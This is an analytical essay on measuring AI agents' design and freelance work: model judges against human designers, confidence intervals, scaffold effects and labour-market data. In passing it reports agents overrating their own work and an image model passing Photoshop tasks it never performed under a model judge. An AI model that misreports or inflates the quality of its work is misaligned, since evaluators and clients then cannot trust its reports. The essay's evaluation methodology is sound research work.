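In newer work on visual design, model judges agree more closely with human judges. Professional designers compared pairs of *FigmaEval* designs without knowing which model had made them, and the model judges gave the higher score to the design they preferred 76.6% of the time. The model judges and designers also ranked the eleven agents similarly, ordering 48 of the 55 possible pairs the same way. The other seven pairs were all among five agents whose win rates were so close (46.8% to 49.5%) that the designers' own ordering could easily be due to chance.

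Detailed questions account for much of this result. When Huang and colleagues asked the same models for one overall score, agreement with the designers was 65.6%. It rose to 71.2% with six broad headings and to 76.6% with the full rubric. Mazeika and colleagues had stopped using rubrics to decide whether work was acceptable, but a rubric seems to help an AI judge choose between two agents.

Studies of other visual work also support asking specific questions or using specialised judges. In *MDMR-Bench* (2026), three commercial models matched a panel of five people on about 85% of yes-or-no questions about generated images. *VisPuzzle* (2026) reports that a scoring function designed for composite charts agreed with people 80% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.2 as a general judge.

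The *FigmaEval* scores don't show whether a client would accept the work, because the benchmark has no professional's design for comparison and no score defined as good enough. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 86.7%, but even Gemini 3.5 Flash, which won only 14% of its comparisons, scored 68%. Opus 5.5 was also one of the three judges. Self-preference could have raised its score, but it can't explain its first place, because the designers ranked it first too.

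*DesignTaste* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave six image models 403 briefs, written for the study and based on award-winning posters, packaging, books and other designs. GPT-6.1 Sol then scored the generated images and the award winners separately. One image model, ArtArk, had a higher average score than the award winners, with 79.6 against 78.3 on posters and 80.7 against 80.3 on the other designs.

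No designers checked these scores, and a panel of designers could easily disagree with the high marks GPT-6.1 Sol gave ArtArk's images. The judge rated all six image models above the winning posters for visual organisation and below them for originality, so ArtArk's lead depends on how much each quality counts. Originality makes up 30% of the total. Award juries may well give it more weight, and the lead disappears if its share rises above about 43% for posters or 36% for the rest. The benchmark's code is also in an online account called ArtArk-AI, which suggests a connection with the winning model.

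Two other studies give reasons to doubt a model's overall verdict on a design. *AUV-Bench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) found moderate agreement between models and professional designers on how good web pages looked. But when the researchers damaged a page in a controlled way and asked for the damaged version, the type of fault and its location, the best model got all three right only 24.7% of the time. *Evaluating Human-LLM Alignment on Visualization Preference* (Bakshi, Wang and Shahid, 2026) found that leading models' verdicts barely varied on pairs of charts that people had disagreed about. Nine designers might therefore disagree about a design even if nine model judges give it matching scores.

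### What would make the pass rates usable

Model judges are already good enough to show developers, quickly and cheaply, whether a new version of an agent is much better than the old one. They are less reliable when the difference is small. All three of Li's judges showed an improvement of 10 to 16 points from Claude Opus 4 to 4.5, while the tests showed an improvement of 4 points, which was within the margin of error.

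Before using a model judge's pass rate in place of one from human judges, evaluators need to compare the two sets of verdicts project by project on the newest agents' work, because the overall pass rates can match even when the verdicts differ. The comparison should report how much acceptable work the model rejects and how much unacceptable work it passes, along with the same figures for a second group of people. To show with 95% confidence that the model passes less than 1% of unacceptable work, evaluators would need to test it on about 300 deliverables that people had rejected, and the model would have to reject all of them.

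Planting faults, such as lettering that nobody can edit or a picture that doesn't match the 3D model, would make this test harder. Evaluators also need to rule out accidental clues. In *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*, Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) randomise which side each work appears on and remove revealing file names. In *VisionQ* (2026), small judge models changed their answers when the order of the options changed.

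One successful test of an AI judge would not show that it can reliably score later agents, because those agents will fail in new ways. Li recommends new audits, in which people judge the old and new versions on the same sample of tasks, and the model's judgments on the remaining tasks make the estimate more precise. In the coding study, adding the model's judgments to an audit of 80 tasks narrowed the margin of error by only 5%.

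People could instead check only the deliverables that the judge passes. For GPT-5.5, that would mean checking 43 projects rather than 240. This would work if the judge rarely rejected acceptable projects, but the Center's results don't show how many of the 15 projects that people accepted were among the 43. A small check of the 197 projects the judge rejected would not be enough to find out. If people looked at 40 of them and found nothing acceptable, the rest could still contain about a dozen successes, nearly as many as GPT-5.5 had in total.

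## What a comparison shows about capability

Human judges found that Claude Fable 5 matched the professional on 38 of the Remote Labor Index's 240 projects. Even if every verdict is right, we can't conclude that AI can do 16% of freelance work, or that an agent has no taste because judges preferred a designer's logo to the agent's.

### From 38 projects to a rate

The 240 projects stand for a much larger number of similar jobs. Even if Fable 5 would succeed on a fixed share of those, luck affects how many of these particular 240 it completes. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. One standard version, the Wilson interval, is

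$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed rate, $n$ is the number of projects and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence.

For Fable 5, $\hat p$ is 38/240, or 0.158. The terms before the ± sign add up to 0.166, and the term after it is 1.96 × 0.0239, or 0.047. Dividing both by 1.016 gives 0.164 ± 0.046, so the interval runs from 11.8% to 21.0%.

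| Result | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 (invented) | 20% | 5.7% to 51.0% |
| 6 of 240 (Manus) | 2.5% | 1.2% to 5.3% |
| 38 of 240 (Fable 5) | 15.8% | 11.8% to 21.0% |
| 99 of 240 (Fable 5.2) | 41.3% | 35.2% to 47.6% |

If judges accepted an agent's designs for two of *ProSoftArena*'s ten creative tasks, the agent's true acceptance rate could be anywhere from 5% to 50%.

The larger benchmark has the same problem when it is used to measure one kind of work. Its 240 projects cover 23 categories, or about ten per category. Music composition, which Mazeika and colleagues put at roughly 6% of the benchmark, has about 14 projects. An overall rate of 15.8% is fairly well established, but a rate for logos alone would be very uncertain.

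Comparing two agents needs a different calculation because both attempted the same projects. The only projects that help show which agent is better are those where one succeeded and the other failed. If the agents were equally good, either would be equally likely to be the one that succeeded, as in a coin toss. Opus 4.8 completed 20 projects and GPT-5.5 completed 15. The evidence that Opus 4.8 is better would be strongest if it had completed all of GPT-5.5's projects and five more. Five coin tosses all land the same way about 6% of the time, so even then the lead would just miss the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Fable 5's lead of 18 projects over Opus 4.8 passes that threshold however many projects both completed.

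These calculations account only for chance. If the freelancers sold unusually tidy projects, or the judges were too lenient, adding more projects of the same kind would only narrow the interval around a wrong estimate.

### What the set-up adds

An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, time and a budget. Mazeika and colleagues ran GPT-5 in two scaffolds. It completed four projects (1.7%) through a command line and two (0.8%) through the screen, and they suggest that models could not yet take full advantage of operating a computer. A difference of two projects is weak evidence for that. Even if the command-line version completed the same two projects as the screen version plus two more, equally good scaffolds that differed on two projects would have both go to the same scaffold half the time by chance.

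The scaffolds differed in their tools as well as their interface. The command-line agents had generators for images, speech and video, with instructions to use them wherever relevant. The paper lists a mouse, a keyboard, screenshots, a file editor and a command shell for the screen-based agent, but no generators. If the command-line version really was better, the generators could be the reason.

The set-up changed much more between the launch tests and July 2026:

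| | Launch tests, 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | OpenHands, a computer-use scaffold by Scale AI, or the agent's own | Claude Code or Codex CLI, with screen control added |
| Time per project | One hour by default for the computer-use agent | Up to 24 hours |
| Cost per project | $2.34 on average, never above $30 | Cap of $50, or $150 for Fable 5 |

In July, the agents also had more than 30 professional programs and a powerful graphics processor for the projects that needed one. The Center for AI Safety added the critic agent because agents tended to overrate their own work. The critic opens the files, takes screenshots and checks them against the brief, and the first agent revises until the critic approves the work or the money runs out. The Center reports that adding the critic improved results, but doesn't give a score for the agents working without it.

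The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% combines better models with better set-ups, and nobody has published the results needed to separate their effects. The set-ups could account for a good deal of the rise. In *GoldiBench*, forcing GPT-6.1 to look at its edits again raised its pass rate from 19% to 50%.

The clearest evidence that the models improved comes from comparing Opus 4.8 with Fable 5, which both ran in Claude Code with a critic. Fable 5 completed nearly twice as many projects. The Center gave it three times the budget because it costs more per token, the small unit of text by which companies charge for models. Both budgets were set so that few projects would reach the limit, which makes the extra money a less likely explanation for the difference, but the Center has not yet studied the effect of spending in detail.

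Running an older model in the new set-up would help a lot in separating the effect of the model from the effect of the set-up. Opus 4.6 scored 4.17% in another Anthropic scaffold, Claude Cowork. If Opus 4.6 reached 8% under the July conditions, Opus 4.8's apparent improvement over it would come almost entirely from the set-up.

The automation rate works best as a lower bound on what the model can do, because a model that fails in one set-up might succeed in a better one, while a success counts however much the scaffold helped. In July 2026, Fable 5 in Claude Code, with a critic, up to a day per project and a $150 budget, could complete at least about 12% of projects like these to a standard that these judges accepted. The 12% is the lower end of the confidence interval. This claim is narrow but fairly solid, provided that the judges' acceptances were right. Wrong rejections would only make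 the estimate too low. The claim will still be true after better models appear, but it will be less informative about what AI can do.

A client also cares what the set-up costs. If every Fable 5 run had used its full $150, the agent would have cost about $947 per accepted project, more than the $633 that the professionals' projects cost on average. The real figure must be lower, because most runs stopped before the cap. Mazeika and colleagues have a measure for savings, which they call autoflation:

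$$\text{autoflation} = 1 - \frac{\sum \min(H, A)}{\sum H}$$

For each project, $H$ is the professional's price and $A$ is the cost of the cheapest agent that completed it. If no agent did, the formula uses the professional's price.

Autoflation leaves out money spent on failures. Suppose a freelancer charges $200 for a project, and a client first spends $50 on an agent that fails. The client pays $250 in total, but autoflation records $200. It measures the saving for a client who knows in advance which projects an agent can do, and that knowledge would be worth a lot when the success rate is 15.8%.

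### A finished picture and the skill behind it

The full brief asked for three bathroom designs, at least three views of each, and a 3D file with textures, but GPT-5.5 generated a picture with no sound 3D model behind it. An image generator can produce a convincing picture of a bathroom without a 3D layout of the room. If the client then wants the basin moved 20 centimetres to the left, someone has to build the 3D model first.

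In other projects, the substitution is harmless. Manus completed a brief for two Halloween-themed Facebook advertisements that had to include recipe photos, a 20% discount and a coupon code. Mazeika and colleagues present this as an example of agents using image generation to complete marketing projects. The success is real, because the client got the two advertisements it needed. It is evidence that Manus can produce an advertisement with an image generator, but it doesn't show whether Manus can use Photoshop.

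The brief usually determines whether the method matters. Remote Labor Index judges are warned in training about agents that submit generated pixel images when the client has asked for vector graphics, which designers can enlarge and edit. The dentist's sign maker would need a vector file, though the two versions of the logo might look identical on a phone.

An evaluator who scores only the picture can rank a system that can't use Photoshop above systems that can. Yang and colleagues note that in the results PSBench reports without layers, success falls from 69.9% on easy Photoshop tasks to 0% on hard ones. Yet an image model that never opened Photoshop passed 86–96% of the hard tasks under PSBench's model judge.

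*GoldiBench* reopens the project file and renders the image again, which catches this when the scoring software can read the file. A judge could ask for a small change that is easy only if the underlying file is sound, such as a wider smile on a logo or a view of a bathroom from the opposite corner.

### Why an agent lost

Comparing an agent's shapeless logo with a polished one gives little indication of why the agent failed. *ProSoftArena* attributes the failure to imprecise dragging and trouble turning an idea into software operations, but an agent with bad taste might have produced the same drawing.

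The written comments of the Remote Labor Index judges have the same weakness as evidence of why agents failed, because the judges saw only the deliverables. An agent might submit an eight-second video because it misread the brief, never watched the result, or reached its one-hour limit. Mazeika and colleagues conclude from the failures that agents often could not check their work and correct their mistakes, particularly in architecture, games and websites. This is plausible and consistent with the later use of a critic.

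Separating causes requires an experiment that changes one thing at a time. *GoldiBench* does this by varying how much of the answer an agent gets. Most of the open models could enter given values almost perfectly when they wrote programs, but when they had only the target image, eleven of the twelve left the picture further from the target, on average, than it started. Someone looking at those pictures might well have blamed clumsy use of the software.

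Another version of the experiment supplied the missing skill by telling GPT-6.1 how far it was from the target after each attempt. With this feedback, the model passed 62% of the tools-only tasks, while a random search with the same tools and number of attempts passed 3–6%. So the model could make sensible corrections once someone measured the error for it.

A similar experiment for the dentist's logo could use four versions of the task:

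1. The agent gets the coordinates and colours of a finished logo and has only to draw it.
2. The agent gets a picture of the finished logo and has to work out the shapes and the steps.
3. The agent gets the dentist's brief and describes a design in words, which an illustrator draws.
4. The agent gets the brief and does everything itself.

An agent that fails the first version probably has trouble controlling the software. If it can copy coordinates but not a picture, it has trouble with seeing or planning. The third version tests the agent's idea without requiring it to draw, because an illustrator works from its written description. A good illustrator will improve a weak idea, so the same illustrator should also draw a designer's written description, without knowing who wrote which.

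Even a clean experiment may not identify one main cause of failure. Suppose a logo succeeds only if the agent has a good idea, plans the steps well and draws accurately, and the agent manages each of these half the time, independently. It then succeeds on 12.5% of logos. Always drawing accurately would raise that to 25%, as would always having a good idea. An evaluator could call drawing the main problem, because fixing it would double the success rate, or a minor one, because three-quarters of the logos would still fail.

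### One good logo or ten alike

Imagine that ten dentists order logos from the same agent, and all ten get a smiling tooth under a yellow sun. Each dentist prefers the agent's logo to one designer's logo, so the agent wins every comparison. But the agent's logos don't distinguish one clinic from another, which is part of a logo's purpose.

If $p_i$ is the share of logos for which a designer or an agent uses concept $i$, the chance that two clients get the same concept is

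$$\sum_i p_i^2$$

An agent that uses the smiling tooth 70% of the time and three other concepts 10% of the time each gives two clients the same concept 52% of the time. A group of designers who spread their work evenly over ten concepts would repeat a concept for two clients 10% of the time. The agent and the designers could still have the same win rate.

The usual comparisons can't detect this difference, so an agent could have a high win rate whether it produces ten original logos or one logo in ten colours. Judges on the Remote Labor Index see one brief at a time, and the *Human Creativity Benchmark* collected one output per model for each prompt. To measure sameness, evaluators would need many designs for the same brief, both from the agent and from different designers, and could then ask people how alike the designs in each group are. Ten designs give 45 pairs to compare, so the judging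 would be expensive but feasible.

Originality is a separate question, because an agent could repeat a single idea that no human has ever had. Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Discover?*, measured novelty and usefulness separately in machine-learning competitions, where the score of a solution shows objectively how well it works. They compared each agent's approach with its own earlier attempts and with 877 to 3,747 public human solutions per competition. For usefulness, they measured how far a solution had moved from a basic submission's score towards the best human's:

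$$\text{impact} = \frac{S - S_{\text{baseline}}}{S_{\text{top}} - S_{\text{baseline}}}$$

The agents' solutions were more novel than those of medal-winning humans but performed worse. During a run, the agents' scores improved while their new attempts became more like their earlier ones.

GPT-5, an AI model, judged the novelty. Its scores for novelty within a run correlated at 0.73 with human labels for 300 attempts, which is reasonably good. The comparison with medal winners is harder to interpret because they submitted their solutions after the competitions had ended, when they could see what had worked for everyone else, so they had good reason to use familiar methods. The experiment also provides no direct evidence about design. It does show why a single preference vote is a poor measure of creativity, since the more unusual of two solutions is not always the better one.

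Creative work also involves revision, which most comparisons leave out. At launch, the Remote Labor Index told agents not to ask questions, while the professional's file may be the version a client accepted after several rounds of comments. This could make the comparison harder for agents. But the professionals supplied the briefs after finishing the work, so a brief may include decisions the client made during the project, which would make the comparison easier.

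A deliverable that looks nearly finished can still need a lot of work. *Компанії наймають фрилансерів виправляти помилки ШІ* (InternetUA, 2026), citing The Guardian, reports that listings for people to fix AI-made work rose by 87% in a year on Freelancer.com and by 70% on Upwork. Graphics were the most common request. One client offered an illustrator about $500 to fix 13 to 15 pictures for a children's book, expecting each to take about 15 minutes, but the illustrator declined. A multimedia editor who was offered a job repairing around 100 tarot card images, with faults such as extra fingers, estimated that one picture could take two or three hours in Photoshop. Some were easier to remake from scratch.

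More people now use AI to make first drafts, so the rise in such listings doesn't show that AI work is getting worse. But the editor's estimate is a reason to be careful with Elo scores based on which deliverable is closer to acceptance. A judge may think an image with two bad hands is almost finished, while the person who has to repair it would rather start again.

### From projects to jobs

An agent that matches the reference has matched one freelancer on one occasion, and a better designer might have beaten both. Even if agents matched the reference 100% of the time, that would show only that they could do as well as the freelancers in the sample, and the sample leaves out much of what freelancers do.

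Some of those omissions make agents look better than they would across all freelance work. Besides teamwork, client contact and physical labour, Mazeika and colleagues left out photography, project management and customer service altogether. They also dropped work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. (A logo has some of this problem too, since nobody can tell on the day of delivery whether parents will remember it.)

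Other omissions lower the automation rate. Mazeika and colleagues excluded content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of those projects, so including them would have revealed little. The automation rate could therefore be higher or lower than the share of all freelance projects that agents can do, and the published figures aren't enough to tell which.

It is also risky to describe an agent by the length of job it can handle. Some AI researchers estimate a model's time horizon, usually the length of task, in human working time, on which it succeeds half the time. They fit a curve such as

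$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = a - b\ln t$$

where $P$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the time a person needs, and $b$ is positive if longer tasks are harder. The horizon is then $e^{a/b}$.

Time horizons work only if success falls as tasks get longer. It doesn't on the Remote Labor Index, so the Center for AI Safety decided not to report them. When the fitted line is nearly flat, the horizon is meaningless. Suppose an agent succeeds on 15.8% of one-hour projects. If $b$ is 0.1, its success rate on 100-hour projects is about 11%, and its 50% horizon is a fraction of a millisecond. If $b$ is −0.1, the rate on 100-hour projects is about 23%, and the agent reaches 50% only on projects that would take a person about 2,000 years.

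Length might still matter within one kind of work. A long animation may be harder for an agent than a short one, even if both are easier than transcribing a song. The benchmark has about ten projects per category, which is too few to test this properly.

The data also have weaknesses that could hide a moderate decline. Professionals reported their own times, often in round numbers, and 16% of the projects have no time at all. Errors in the times would flatten the line, but the times can't be mostly noise because they correlate strongly with the projects' prices (0.785 on logarithmic scales). Small groups also make the success rates imprecise. If an agent succeeds on 8 of 50 projects of similar length, the 95% interval for its rate runs from 8% to 29%.

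Benchmarks can't show what clients will do with an agent that succeeds on some projects, so data from real marketplaces are also useful. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork published in November 2026, found shifting demand for freelance services and new combinations of skills. Projects related to AI had larger budgets and involved more work.

*Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026), from the Indian business site Makhana Mornings, reports that fixed-price budgets were about 52% higher for AI-related postings than for others in the same type of work and month. Hourly rates were only 1.5% higher. Among hourly contracts that led to paid work, the AI-related ones involved about 41% more hours in the first 90 days. These figures come from different sets of contracts, so they can't be combined to calculate one worker's earnings, but they suggest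 that clients were buying more work rather than paying much more per hour.

These associations don't show that AI caused the larger budgets. Clients may be more likely to involve AI in their more ambitious projects. The study also can't measure how many projects agents have taken over. A dentist who gets an acceptable logo from an agent has no reason to post the job, so that project never enters the data. Both organisations have a commercial interest in the subject, since OpenAI sells AI models and Upwork earns money from freelance contracts.

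Freelancers can also use AI themselves, which the Remote Labor Index doesn't test. A research brief in the UCLA Anderson Review describes a study of nearly 50,000 Upwork freelancers from 2021 to early 2026, which found that more and less skilled workers seemed to have become more interchangeable. The researchers suggest that experienced workers may lose part of their advantage if AI lets less experienced ones produce similar work. An agent that fails most projects on its own could still help narrow that gap, because a novice designer may need help with only the parts of a logo that the agent does well.
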